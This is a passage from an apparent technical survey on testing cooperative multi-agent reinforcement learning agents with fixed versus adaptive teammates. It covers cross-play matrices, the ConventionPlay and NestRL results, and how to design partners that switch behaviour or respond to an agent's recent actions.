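The last column suggests that waiting is a cause. The adaptive partners had learned to wait. When paired with a scripted teammate, they committed after it in 85.5% of episodes, typically 5 steps later. An agent trained only with scripted teammates has had the same kind of training as these partners, so the test pairs two agents that have learned to wait for the other to commit. The two architectures whose tendency to commit first rose most, LIAMX and Generalist, also gained most in success.

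This evidence is still indirect. The commitment figures exclude episodes in which no recipe reached the plate, including the complete deadlocks. In the remaining episodes, the NestRL agent succeeded 88.7% of the time when it committed first and 83.1% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second experiment used level-based foraging with three types of fruit, where both agents had to stand next to the same fruit and load it at the same time. Here every tested agent met the same ten adaptive partners, so the comparison between agents is fair.

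| Agent | Fixed partners | Held-out adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 94% | 86% |
| Generalist | 95% | 58% |
| LILI | 95% | 50% |
| LIAM | 94% | 46% |
| LIAMX | 93% | 38% |

With fixed partners, all five agents score within 2 percentage points of each other. With adaptive partners, their scores span 48 points, and the two agents that tied for first with fixed partners score 37 and 45 points lower.

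### ConventionPlay: three test populations

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, compared fixed partners with two kinds of adaptive partner in three tasks:

- In the matrix game, two agents choose among eight actions 20 times and score when they match. Each sees its partner's last three actions.
- In the rendezvous task, two agents moving on a plane have to meet at one of six landmarks.
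- In Task-Relay, two agents build an object by one of five methods. Only one can hold the object at a time and changing tools takes time, so one agent should prepare the next tool while the other works.

Each task has a version in which all the conventions earn the same reward and versions in which some earn more. The fixed partners each follow one convention. The learned adaptive partners are frozen networks that can follow some conventions but not all. The hand-coded adaptive partners also have limited repertoires, but follow simple rules. In the matrix game, for example, such a partner repeats a default action until the tested agent plays another action in the partner's repertoire, then repeats that action for the rest of the episode. All these adaptive partners are reactive, as are NestRL's trained ones. The only teammates in either study that could learn during the test are the 25 participants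 in NestRL's user study.

The paper reports the results on two scales, and the choice between them can reverse a conclusion. Normalised return scales the team's reward to the range of the task. Coordination efficiency divides it by the best return achievable with the particular partner, as *JaxAHT* does. If conventions differ in reward, the best achievable return is low with a partner that can follow only a poor convention, and usually higher with one that can choose among several. In the matrix game with different payoffs, the normalised return of ConventionPlay's own agent rises from 37 with fixed partners to 53 with learned adaptive ones, but its efficiency falls from 86% to 81%. More reward was available with the adaptive partners, but the agent collected a smaller share of it.

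Efficiency is therefore the better scale for comparing populations. The table gives efficiency for four training methods. Each cell lists the values with fixed, learned adaptive and hand-coded adaptive partners, in that order. FCP trains an agent with self-play agents and their earlier checkpoints. SyKLRBR builds agents in levels (five here) and trains each level with a mixture of all the levels below it. CoMeDi (BC) produces partners with incompatible conventions and trains its agent through self-play and imitation of those partners. ConventionPlay trains with both fixed partners and adaptive partners that have limited repertoires.

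| Task and payoffs | FCP | SyKLRBR | CoMeDi (BC) | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, equal | 95, 67, 94 | 95, 65, 94 | 68, 67, 45 | 94, 87, 94 |
| Matrix game, different | 95, 39, 49 | 93, 42, 46 | 45, 60, 9 | 86, 81, 51 |
| Rendezvous, equal | 90, 94, 86 | 98, 99, 93 | 67, 67, 70 | 92, 98, 89 |
| Rendezvous, different | 87, 75, 63 | 88, 74, 63 | 30, 32, 20 | 97, 91, 78 |
| Task-Relay, equal | 91, 85, 82 | 89, 9, 4 | 64, 55, 46 | 84, 86, 75 |
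| Task-Relay, different | 53, 18, 28 | 61, 4, 11 | 27, 11, 29 | 63, 67, 68 |

The largest drop is SyKLRBR's in Task-Relay with equal payoffs, where its normalised return falls from 87.6 with fixed partners to 8.6 with learned adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the poor results in this task to a deadlock in which each agent repeats non-committal actions until the other commits. The hand-coded partners are a more direct check because their rules never let them choose the method of manufacture. An agent that waits for them to choose will wait until the episode ends, and SyKLRBR's efficiency with them is 4%.

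In the rendezvous task with equal payoffs, by contrast, SyKLRBR's normalised return falls only from 97.5 to 94.4, and its efficiency does not fall. This is plausibly because movement is gradual and visible, so each agent can see the other turning towards a landmark and correct its course before either arrives. In the matrix game, neither agent can react to a mismatch until it has already happened.

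In the matrix game with different payoffs, FCP leads CoMeDi (BC) by 95% to 45% with fixed partners but trails it by 39% to 60% with learned adaptive partners. With hand-coded adaptive partners, FCP leads again, by 49% to 9%. Testing with only one of the two adaptive populations would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about adaptive partners in general. When payoffs in the same game are equal, FCP loses 28 points with learned adaptive partners but almost nothing with hand-coded ones, which keep to their default action long enough for a follower to match it.

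ConventionPlay's agent generally performs best, but the learned adaptive partners give it an advantage because they came from the same sampling procedure as its training partners. The hand-coded partners are more independent. With them, the agent's lead over FCP in the matrix game with different payoffs shrinks to 2 points, and a variant that groups conventions by another method scores 42%, below FCP. The agent's lead in Task-Relay with different payoffs remains large.

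Probing for a better convention also lowers ConventionPlay's score with fixed partners. When its partner is committed to the worst convention, the agent probes for 3 to 6 steps, while most baselines conform within 1 to 3. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss at 0–5% when conventions have different payoffs. In normalised return the agent mostly stays within that range, but it trails the best baseline by 7 points in one such version of Task-Relay. In efficiency, it trails FCP by 9 points in the matrix game with different payoffs. A few wasted rounds out of 20 are a large share of what the agent can earn with a partner that follows a poor convention, even if they are a small share of the task's maximum.

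### Adaptation or unfamiliarity?

Most of the baselines in these studies had never trained with an adaptive partner. Their scores with such a partner might fall because it adapts, or just because it behaves in ways they have not seen. These causes are especially hard to separate in NestRL's comparison, because the baselines trained with the scripts used as fixed test partners but had never encountered the adaptive ones.

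An agent can perform much worse with new partners simply because they lead it into unfamiliar states. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added states that might arise with unknown partners to an agent's training in the standard version of Overcooked. They concluded that failures with new partners in that version came largely from poor coverage of such states, and less from more sophisticated coordination problems. The result does not carry over directly to NestRL's kitchen, where the cooks must also agree on a recipe. In their own redesigned version of the game, Gessler and colleagues found that even exhaustive coverage was not enough to prevent these failures.

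Several results suggest that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. NestRL's foraging agent trained only with adaptive partners, yet it succeeded 94% of the time with scripts it had never trained with, so a new fixed partner was evidently easy to handle. SyKLRBR's higher levels do train with adaptive agents, and it still collapsed in Task-Relay. However, those training partners had learned to follow the whole range of conventions, so partners that could follow only some of them were new to it.

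Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent built on a language model, GPT-6.1, that had trained with neither kind of partner. It succeeded in every episode with fixed partners. With adaptive partners that could make all the recipes, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, a difference too small to rule out chance. In a larger kitchen with six recipes, where each adaptive partner could make only two, it succeeded in 33%. Training with one kind of partner cannot explain that gap. The partners may be part of the cause. They had trained only with scripts, so a language model's behaviour was unfamiliar to them, and a network, unlike a script that ignores its partner, can respond badly to unfamiliar behaviour.

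Sriraman and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of adaptation by varying how long a partner adapts. They took the learned adaptive partners from the matrix game, let each run normally for a set number of steps, and then made it repeat its last action until the end. ConventionPlay's agent did slightly worse than the leading baselines when partners stopped adapting early, as it does with fixed partners, but it outperformed them by a growing margin as partners adapted for longer.

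The short-adapting and long-adapting partners are the same networks with the same training and repertoires, so differences between sets of partners cannot produce the trend. But unfamiliarity could still contribute to it, because a partner that settles after two steps resembles the fixed partners the baselines trained with, and one that adapts for 15 does not. The stopping time can also change the best achievable return, since a partner that stops early may be stuck with a poor action. The curve is therefore good evidence that the baselines' disadvantage grows with adaptation, but weaker evidence about how much of it would remain if they had practised with long-adapting partners. NestRL's retraining tests this, and practice recovers much of the loss.

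A recording can separate the effect of a partner that changes from the effect of one that responds. In the matching game, two copiers produce the sequence left, right, left, right. A half-switcher playing with a recording of one of them matches in about a third of the rounds, but with a live copier it scores 98. The recorded partner starts out just as changeable as the live one, so the 65-point difference comes from the live partner's responses. The copier itself scores 0 in both cases, so a partner that merely alternated would have exposed its weakness. Recordings work best in repeated games. In a kitchen task, the recorded cook may soon walk into a new partner standing where the original partner was not.

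### When fixed teammates understate performance

Adaptive partners can also make up for a tested agent's faults. The robot that never switches doors scores 0 with a fixed partner at the other door and 99 with a partner that copies it, because the copying partner does all the adjusting.

Sriraman and colleagues found this pattern in a workshop version of their study from earlier in 2026. In its matrix game, all four methods were more efficient with adaptive partners than with fixed ones, by 8 to 18 points across the versions with equal and different payoffs. An agent trained simply as a best response to fixed partners went from 77.5% to 85.8% with equal payoffs and from 47.8% to 65.4% with different ones. In the rendezvous task with different payoffs, every method lost 7 to 20 points with adaptive partners. The later version of the study used a different matrix game and sampled its partners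 differently, and most methods lost efficiency in that game with the learned adaptive partners. The direction of the error therefore depends on the partners and the task, so a tester cannot correct a fixed-partner score by subtracting a standard amount.

People may compensate in the same way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared agents trained in self-play with "human-aware" agents, which were trained alongside a model that imitated human players. The self-play agents did much worse than the human-aware ones when paired with a fixed stand-in for a human, a second imitation model trained on different games. With 60 real participants, the human-aware agents still did better overall, but the effect was weaker. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one cramped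 kitchen, for instance, these agents kept to a particular route to deliver soup even if someone was standing in the way, and people could learn to keep clear, which the fixed stand-in could not do. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, because real people differ from an imitation model in many ways besides adapting.

### A diagnostic procedure

A tester who has a score from fixed teammates can check how much it depends on them as follows.

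1. Choose fixed and adaptive partners that know the same conventions and have similar skill. Use more than one kind of adaptive partner, including at least one with hand-written rules, so that its response to any behaviour is known.
2. Estimate the best return achievable with each partner, and divide each score by it before comparing populations. Keep the raw returns as well.
3. Run the same tested agents with both populations, from the same starting states, and clear the partners' memory between agents. Include starts in which the two sides favour different conventions, since two copiers look perfect if they happen to start together.
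4. Compare the rankings as well as the averages, and look at the results partner by partner. An average of 50% can mean that every partnership half works or that half of them fail completely.
5. Make the adaptive partners stop adapting after 0, 2, 5 and 10 steps, for example, and plot each agent's efficiency against the stopping time. In a repeated game, add a recorded partner.
6. Read the logs of the worst runs. Count the rounds in which both agents switched at once and the steps before either committed to anything. Check whether an exploratory action by the tested agent preceded a lasting change in the partner, and whether the team settled on the best convention that the partner knew.
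7. If scores fall, retrain the tested agent with a separate set of adaptive partners and repeat the test with the held-out ones. A recovery means that the agent's design can cope with such partners and that its training had left them out.

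## Checking whether a score depends on partners trained together

Training two agents together gives each an adaptive partner, which tests with fixed teammates lack. But the agents also adapt to each other's habits, so a high joint score may depend on arbitrary choices that no agent outside the pair shares.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. The nine levers are interchangeable, so agents from separate training runs match with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average. The tenth lever would earn 0.9 with any partner that reasoned the same way, but training for the highest joint score never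 selects it.

The same thing happened in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with an algorithm called SAD. Each averaged 23.97 points with the partner it had trained with, but the agents averaged only 2.52 in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired with each other. In one case, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and a partner from another run took this as an instruction to play the second card.

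### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose one robot can see which of three doors is unlocked, and another has to carry a crate through it. The first robot can communicate only by lighting a red, green or blue lamp, and each door is unlocked equally often. Four pairs of robots train separately and learn these codes:

| Pair | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Middle | Right |
| B | Middle | Right | Left |
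| C | Right | Left | Middle |
| D | Left | Right | Middle |

A cross-play matrix gives the score for every combination of signaller and carrier, here as the percentage of crates that get through.

| | Carrier A | Carrier B | Carrier C | Carrier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Signaller B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Signaller C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Signaller D | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100 |

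The diagonal cells pair robots that trained together, and the other cells pair strangers. If X_ij is the score of signaller i with carrier j, and there are S training runs, the two averages are

self-play = (1/S) Σ_i X_ii

cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} X_ij.

In this example, the two scores are 100% and about 17%, a gap of 83 percentage points. A carrier that ignored the lamp and always went left would succeed 33% of the time, so following a stranger's code is on average worse than having no signal.

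The individual cells can reveal more than the averages. A row that is low even on the diagonal suggests a weak agent. A block of high scores away from the diagonal suggests that several runs share a convention, and Sriraman and colleagues identify conventions this way. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) reports a matrix with such clusters, in which agents scored nearly as well with others in their cluster as in self-play, and close to zero with agents outside it. If ten agents split into two such clusters of five, each shares a convention with four of the other nine. The average cross-play score is then about 44% of the self-play score, although no pair scores near that.

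Low cross-play can have causes other than different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents whose training rewarded low cross-play, as some methods do to make a population diverse. These agents learned to recognise an unfamiliar partner and then play badly on purpose, even where their conventions were otherwise similar. Joint training also does not always produce private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), cross-play among five separately trained driving agents closely matched self-play.

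High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere suggest that a training method produces agents that work well only with the partners they trained with. In a set of test teammates, however, this pattern is desirable. *JaxAHT* pairs each test teammate with the best responses to all the others, and low scores off the diagonal mean that the teammates require different responses.

The matrix also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Eight training runs give 28 pairings, but each run appears in seven of them, so one weak run lowers seven scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use each run in only one pairing per implementation to avoid this overlap when they estimate standard errors.

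### NestRL's co-training experiment

Biswas and colleagues tested co-trained agents in the three-recipe version of Overcooked described earlier. They used independent PPO, in which both agents in a pair update their policies at the same time with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners and in 18.75% with unseen partners.

Disagreement about the recipe explains only some of these failures. The cross-play matrix covers nine training runs, and some agents failed together even though both had converged on the same recipe. The cross-play average is consistent with this. No matter how nine agents are divided among three recipes, at least a quarter of the pairings between runs share a recipe, so the average would be at least 25% if sharing a recipe were enough to succeed.

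Biswas and colleagues take failures between agents that agree on a recipe as a sign of private signals. This can't be confirmed from the matrix alone, because such agents can also fail when a stranger's route or timing leads them into unfamiliar states.

Under nested training, where each agent learns with frozen partners from the level below, the drops were much smaller:

| Architecture | Drop from training partners to unseen partners, in percentage points |
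|---|---|
| LIAMX | 4.9 |
| Generalist | 10.1 |
| NestRL's own | 13.5 |
| PACE | 15.0 |
| LILI | 24.9 |
| LIAM | 27.7 |

Adding these drops to the earlier success rates with unseen partners shows that all six architectures succeeded about 93% to 98% of the time with their training partners. Their success with unseen partners varied far more, so even under nested training, scores with training partners are a poor guide to scores with unseen ones.

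The experiment does not isolate the effect of simultaneous learning. Each co-trained agent practised with one partner, while each nested agent practised with a pool of ten. The unseen partners also differed, since those in the nested test had learned to follow any of the three recipes. A cleaner comparison would train one agent within a group of ten simultaneous learners and another with ten frozen partners, then test both with the same unseen partners.

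### The theorem on signalling conventions

Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training avoids what they call signalling conventions. In their terms, a joint solution is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, and two solutions are compatible if exchanging partners between them produces solutions again. A signalling convention is a joint solution that relies on an arbitrary protocol irrelevant to the task and is incompatible with every other solution. According to the theorem, no policy learned at any level belongs to a signalling convention if three assumptions hold:

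1. The level-0 policies are hand-designed and contain no signalling conventions.
2. At each higher level, the learner maximises its average return with a pool of at least two policies from the level below, each equally likely to be its partner. Some single policy, which may use the history of play, forms a joint solution with every member of the pool.
3. The lower-level policies stay frozen while the learner trains.

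The main step of the proof is short. Let V_j(π) be the return of policy π with pool member j, and V_j* the best possible return with that member. For a pool of k members,

(1/k) Σ_j V_j(π) ≤ (1/k) Σ_j V_j*,

and the two sides are equal only if π is a best response to every member. The second assumption says that some policy achieves equality, so a learner that maximises the average must achieve it too. The learner therefore forms a joint solution with every member of the pool, which a policy in a signalling convention cannot do.

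The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Under this definition, a policy that forms joint solutions with two different partners cannot belong to a signalling convention, whether or not anyone designed the lowest level by hand or froze the partners. Agents that learn simultaneously would also avoid signalling conventions if they met the same condition.

That condition is hard to meet. In the crate game, no single policy is a best response both to a partner that always goes left and to one that always goes right, because the agent has to choose a door for the first crate before it knows which partner it has. The condition is more plausible in Overcooked, where an agent can watch its partner for a few steps and still deliver in time. Even there, training did not reach the exact maximum, since agents trained with the scripted partners did slightly worse with them than the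 language-model agent did.

The definition is also narrow. Suppose two carriers both learn pair A's lamp code but wait in different places between crates. The signaller forms a joint solution with each of them, so neither solution counts as a signalling convention. But carriers that learned any of the other five possible codes would go to the wrong doors. The theorem doesn't guarantee success with outsiders, so a tester still has to measure it.

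### Partners from several generating procedures

A test with new random seeds can still flatter an agent if the same procedure produced its training and test partners. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, examined this in a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The tested agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. The partners came from four procedures:

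- Constrained partners learned to fly with human-like reaction delays and limits on what they could perceive.
- PBT, or population-based training, produced a population whose members trained with frozen versions of one another.
- FCP partners came from 15 separate training runs, each saved at three levels of skill.
- MARL partners trained jointly with a main-engine agent, with the two taking turns to learn.

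The researchers trained ten replicate agents for each procedure and tested each agent with 15 partners from every procedure, for a total of 96,000 episodes. The partners were new to the agents, except that each MARL agent also met the partner it had trained with. The test partners did not learn, so the study measures the effect of unfamiliar partners but not the effect of partners that learn during the test.

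| Agent's training partners | Average return, same procedure | Average return, other three procedures | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (+23.1 to +125.3) |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to +5.5) |

Simmons and colleagues conclude that all the agents depend on how their partners were generated, except those trained with constrained partners. The 63.1-point rise when these agents moved to partners from the other procedures is weak evidence for this, because those partners were easier for every agent than constrained ones.

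The researchers also compared agents using only procedures that neither had trained with. In these comparisons, the agents trained with constrained partners were 4.5 points behind the PBT agents and 4.0 ahead of the FCP agents, and both differences could be due to chance. When paired with constrained partners, they were 10.5 points ahead of the PBT agents and 20.8 ahead of the FCP agents. The intervals are wide, but the larger leads suggest that these agents also benefit from familiar partners.

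Replicating the training runs matters because a single run may be unusually strong or weak. Each average for one kind of agent with one kind of partner covers 6,000 episodes but only ten training runs and 15 partners. The researchers therefore calculated the intervals by resampling runs and partners with replacement 5,000 times. They note that resampling individual episodes would have made the intervals several times too narrow. The tests that Biswas and colleagues used to compare drops do treat episodes as independent, so the p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁰, overstate the certainty. The smallest difference they found between co-trained and nested agents is still 53.6 percentage points.

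### Which differences to hold out

Testers should hold out random seeds, generating methods and learning algorithms separately, because each supports a different claim.

| What is new about the test partners | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The agent does not rely on choices peculiar to one training run |
| Generating method | It does not rely on habits that one way of building partners produces |
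| Learning algorithm | It does not rely on habits shared by partners that learn in one way |

Scores in Hanabi can differ widely between these levels. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested agents from two methods designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

| Agent | With itself | With other versions from the same algorithm | With agents from other algorithms |
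|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play with an auxiliary task | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |

The off-belief agent leads in the first two columns and trails in the third. The other agents in the study included weak players, including a bot that moves at random, so incompatible conventions may not explain the whole drop. But *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) also notes that methods of this kind do poorly with agents trained by different algorithms. People can be even harder to coordinate with. One self-play agent in Hu and colleagues' study scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, and 9.15 with human players.

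Two research teams that use the same algorithm may also write different code for it. Wolski and colleagues created 22 implementations of Other-Play for a cooperative game called Yokai, varying details such as the network architecture and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded 11 that performed poorly in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. New seeds were an adequate substitute for new implementations here, but the study covers only one game and one method, Other-Play, which was designed to prevent arbitrary conventions.

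Researchers can easily claim a higher level than their test supports. NestRL's unseen partners came from the same procedure as its training partners, with new seeds, so Biswas and colleagues describe the test as measuring generalisation "within the generated partner class". Simmons and colleagues vary the generating method, but all their partners learned with a version of PPO, so their results do not extend to other learning algorithms. Jing and colleagues train with partners produced by reinforcement learning and test with hand-written ones. This is a severe test, but it both changes the generating method and removes learning, so we cannot tell which change caused a low score.

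If teammates learn during the test, they should also use a learning algorithm that the agent did not encounter in training. An agent that copes with Q-learners from new random seeds may still fail with a partner that uses fictitious play, which can take far longer to change its behaviour.

A tester can start with partners trained from new seeds, then change the method of generating partners while keeping the learning algorithm, and then change the algorithm, reporting a separate score at each stage. The tester should not use any of these partners to choose the agent's settings. *JaxAHT* keeps a third set of teammates for choosing settings, separate from those used in training and in the final test.

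## Choosing test partners that adapt

Few published test partners adapt, so a tester who wants adaptive partners usually has to build them. The four main options, from least to most adaptive, are partners that switch behaviour on a schedule, respond to the tested agent's last few actions, use a network trained to respond to a set of fixed partners, or keep learning throughout the test. The best achievable return generally becomes harder to calculate as partners become more adaptive.

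### Partners that switch on a schedule

The simplest method is to replace one fixed-behaviour partner with another partway through a run, using two partners that need different responses. The tested agent then has to notice the change and work out what its new partner is doing. This is not strictly adaptive, because the tested agent has no influence on the change.

This is hard for agents that infer a teammate's type from its actions. Taylor-Davies and colleagues note that such agents have traditionally kept a probability for each type on a list and updated it by Bayes' rule. According to Mirsky and colleagues, these agents typically assume that the type never changes. Suppose an agent in the crate game considers two types of partner, one that goes left 80% of the time and one that goes right 80% of the time. Each left-hand choice multiplies the odds for the first type by 4, and each right-hand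 choice divides them by 4. After 20 crates with 16 left-hand choices, the odds are 4¹², or about 17 million to one. If the partner now changes type, the odds take about 20 more crates to return to even. An agent that never let either probability fall below 1% would need only about six. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on when the partner switches, so a tester should vary the timing.

Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, built a test in which the partner changes its behaviour. Two predators move around a grid with six stationary prey and succeed only if both capture the same one. The partner's type is the prey it is pursuing, and it changes target at times the experimenters choose. A predator that begins a capture cannot move again, so a tested agent with an outdated belief can make the run fail by committing to the wrong prey.

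Their agent discards its old evidence when it detects a change. The detector is a neural network that receives the likelihood of each recent action under each of the six types. It outputs either "no change" or one of the 30 possible changes from one type to another. Its accuracy depended heavily on how many recent steps it received.

| Steps in the window | Correct answers | Mean squared error in the time of the change |
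|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |

The detector tests for a change in the middle of its window, so with a 20-step window it detects a change about ten steps late. Teams still finished faster with the 20-step window than with shorter ones. With windows of 10 or 14 steps, they took longer than with an agent that ignored the possibility of change.

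Ravula and colleagues could draw this conclusion because they included an agent unaware that types can change and one that always knows the partner's current type, which gives the best achievable result. They also included runs in which the type never changes, so any change detected is a false alarm. In these runs, the 20-step detector did as well as the unaware agent, while the two shortest windows and an older Bayesian detector slowed the team down.

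The partner's randomness also affects the difficulty. Its program first gives 90% probability to the next step on the shortest path, then applies a softmax that evens out the probabilities. With five moves available, the partner takes the intended step only about 59% of the time. This probably makes the types harder to tell apart in a short window, so a tester should report the final action probabilities as well as the initial ones.

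Newer work swaps partners between episodes as well as within them. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), which introduced the PACE architecture, replaced the partners after the fifth of ten episodes of a cooking game without telling the tested agent when. When PACE detects a change in its reward, it clears its record of play and starts exploring again. It succeeded in 55.3% of episodes with unchanging partners and 43.5% with the swap. Slow detection explains at most part of this drop, because even an agent told exactly when the swap happened would have only five episodes to learn about each partner instead of ten. Testing an agent that receives a signal at the swap would separate the two effects.

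*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent for partners that may change strategy several times within an episode. The agent predicts the partner's next action under each strategy on its list and shifts its belief towards the strategies that predict well. Over T steps, with N strategies and a partner whose strategy divides the episode into at most m segments, its extra prediction loss grows no faster than a constant times

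√(T (m ln N + m ln(T/m))).

For 400 steps and five strategies, this expression rises from about 55 with one segment to about 100 with four. A tester can therefore also vary the number of switches. However, the guarantee covers prediction errors, and one wrong prediction can reduce reward much more in some tasks than in others.

Scheduled switching does not test whether an agent can lead its partner, break a deadlock or avoid provoking an unhelpful change, so an agent that only follows its partner can get a nearly perfect score.

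### Responders with bounded memory

A bounded-memory responder works like fictitious play but counts only the tested agent's last few actions. The copier in the crate game does this with a memory of one crate.

*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) shows how to lead such a partner when both agents receive the same payoff. In its main example, the tested agent chooses a row of the payoff matrix and the partner chooses a column.

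| | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent plays a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Tested agent plays a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Tested agent plays a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Suppose the tested agent and its partner have been playing a0 and b0. Neither can gain by changing alone, so an agent that plays the best response to its partner's last action will earn 25 points a round forever. The best outcome is 40 points a round, from a2 and b2. A partner that remembers one round plays b0 after a0, b1 after a1 and b2 after a2. The tested agent can switch straight to a2 or play a1 first.

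| Round | Direct route | Payoff | Gradual route | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a0, b0 | 25 | a0, b0 | 25 |
| 2 | a2, b0 | 0 | a1, b0 | 10 |
| 3 | a2, b2 | 40 | a2, b1 | 33 |
| 4 | a2, b2 | 40 | a2, b2 | 40 |

Stone and colleagues compare routes by their total shortfall from 40 points a round. The shortfall is 15 + 40 = 55 for the direct route and 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 for the gradual route, so the gradual route is better although it takes a round longer to reach the best outcome. By the fourth round, both routes have earned more in total than staying at a0.

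A longer memory reverses the order of the two routes. If the partner remembers three rounds, the tested agent has to play a2 twice before the partner abandons b0, so the direct route has a total shortfall of 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual route, the agent has to play a1 twice to bring the partner to b1, then a2 three times to bring it to b2. The paper gives this route's total as 106, but it adds the first round's payoff of 25 instead of its shortfall of 15. The correct total is 15 + 60 + 21 = 96, so the direct route is better by one point. On either route, leading now takes seven rounds to overtake staying at a0, so in a six-round test an agent that leads would score lower than one that stays.

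Gradual routes are useful more often as the number of actions grows. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 games of each size, with a best payoff of 100 and the others drawn at random between 0 and 100. When the partner remembered one round, going straight to the best action was not optimal from at least one starting point in 44 of the games with three actions per player, 651 of those with seven and 928 of those with ten. In a pure matching game, where every mismatch earns nothing, a detour through another convention with such a partner only adds mismatched rounds. Testing whether an agent can plan a gradual route therefore requires a game in which some mismatches earn something.

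The main advantage of these partners is that the tester can calculate the best achievable return exactly, by working backwards from the best outcome. But the calculation grows exponentially with the number of rounds the partners remember. In 30 seconds on a laptop of the time, the researchers' program could solve games with 60 actions per agent when the memory was one round, nine when it was three rounds and only four when it was five.

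Making the partner act at random some of the time changes how the tested agent's best strategy is calculated, and sometimes which outcome the agent should aim for. In one of the paper's games, the agent should aim for an outcome worth 100 as long as the partner acts at random no more than 30% of the time. At 40%, it does better to aim for an outcome worth 99, because the row containing that outcome has a higher average payoff when the partner picks a random column. Adding teammates can also make the best outcome unreachable. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that the best strategy may then be to lead the team into a repeating cycle of joint actions. Dividing the tested agent's score by the largest number in the payoff table would then be unfair to it.

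Tests with these partners show whether an agent will accept a short-term loss to reach a better convention, and the partners' memory length determines how much patience the agent needs. The partners do not lead, and they forget the tested agent's mistakes after a few rounds. Stone and colleagues leave open what happens if the teammate also tries to lead. They also assume the leader knows the partner's rule. An ad hoc team agent has to discover that rule, so the calculated optimum may be unattainable for any agent that starts without knowing it.

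### Responders trained with a limited set of conventions

Calculating a best response to the last few actions is rarely practical in a cooking game or a robot simulation, so a tester can instead train a network to respond. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman and colleagues) gives a procedure for making partners trained this way differ in what they can do.

1. Train a population of agents in self-play from different random seeds. The study used 40 in its matrix game and 30 in each of the other tasks.
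2. Calculate the population's cross-play matrix.
3. Group agents whose rows are similar, and treat each group as a convention.
4. Give each new partner a set of at least two conventions but not all of them.
5. Draw the same number of agents from each convention in the set, and train the partner to maximise its average return with them. Its network needs a memory so that it can infer which convention it is facing.

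Suppose the crate room has three doors, and a crate earns 10 points if both robots go left, 8 if both use the middle and 6 if both go right. Six robots, two for each door, have trained separately. Each robot has a row listing its payoff with each of the six, which is (10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0) for both left-goers and (0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0) for both middle-goers. Sriraman and colleagues scale the rows and measure the similarity of agents i and j as exp(−‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²). If we divide by the top payoff of 10, the similarity is 1 for the two left-goers and about 0.04 for a left-goer and a middle-goer, so the three groups are easy to find. A partner trained with the middle and right groups should learn to try the middle, which earns more, and switch to the right if it sees the other robot there. The tested agent has to find out that it can earn at most 8 points a crate with this partner.

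A tester who already knows the conventions can skip the third step when building test partners. Sriraman and colleagues built their test population from fixed partners with known labels, and used clustering only for training. Their alternative to clustering factorises the cross-play matrix and assumes that any two agents with the same convention are compatible. This assumption fails if a convention requires agents to take different roles, such as one robot holding the door while the other carries.

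The way a tester samples the sets of conventions also matters. The procedure samples pairs first, then sets of three, and so on until it has enough partners. The rendezvous task had six conventions, which make 15 possible pairs, and the study used 12 learned test partners for it. Task-Relay had five conventions, which make 10 pairs, and 10 learned partners. All of these partners may therefore have been able to follow just two conventions. A wider test would include some partners that can follow three or more.

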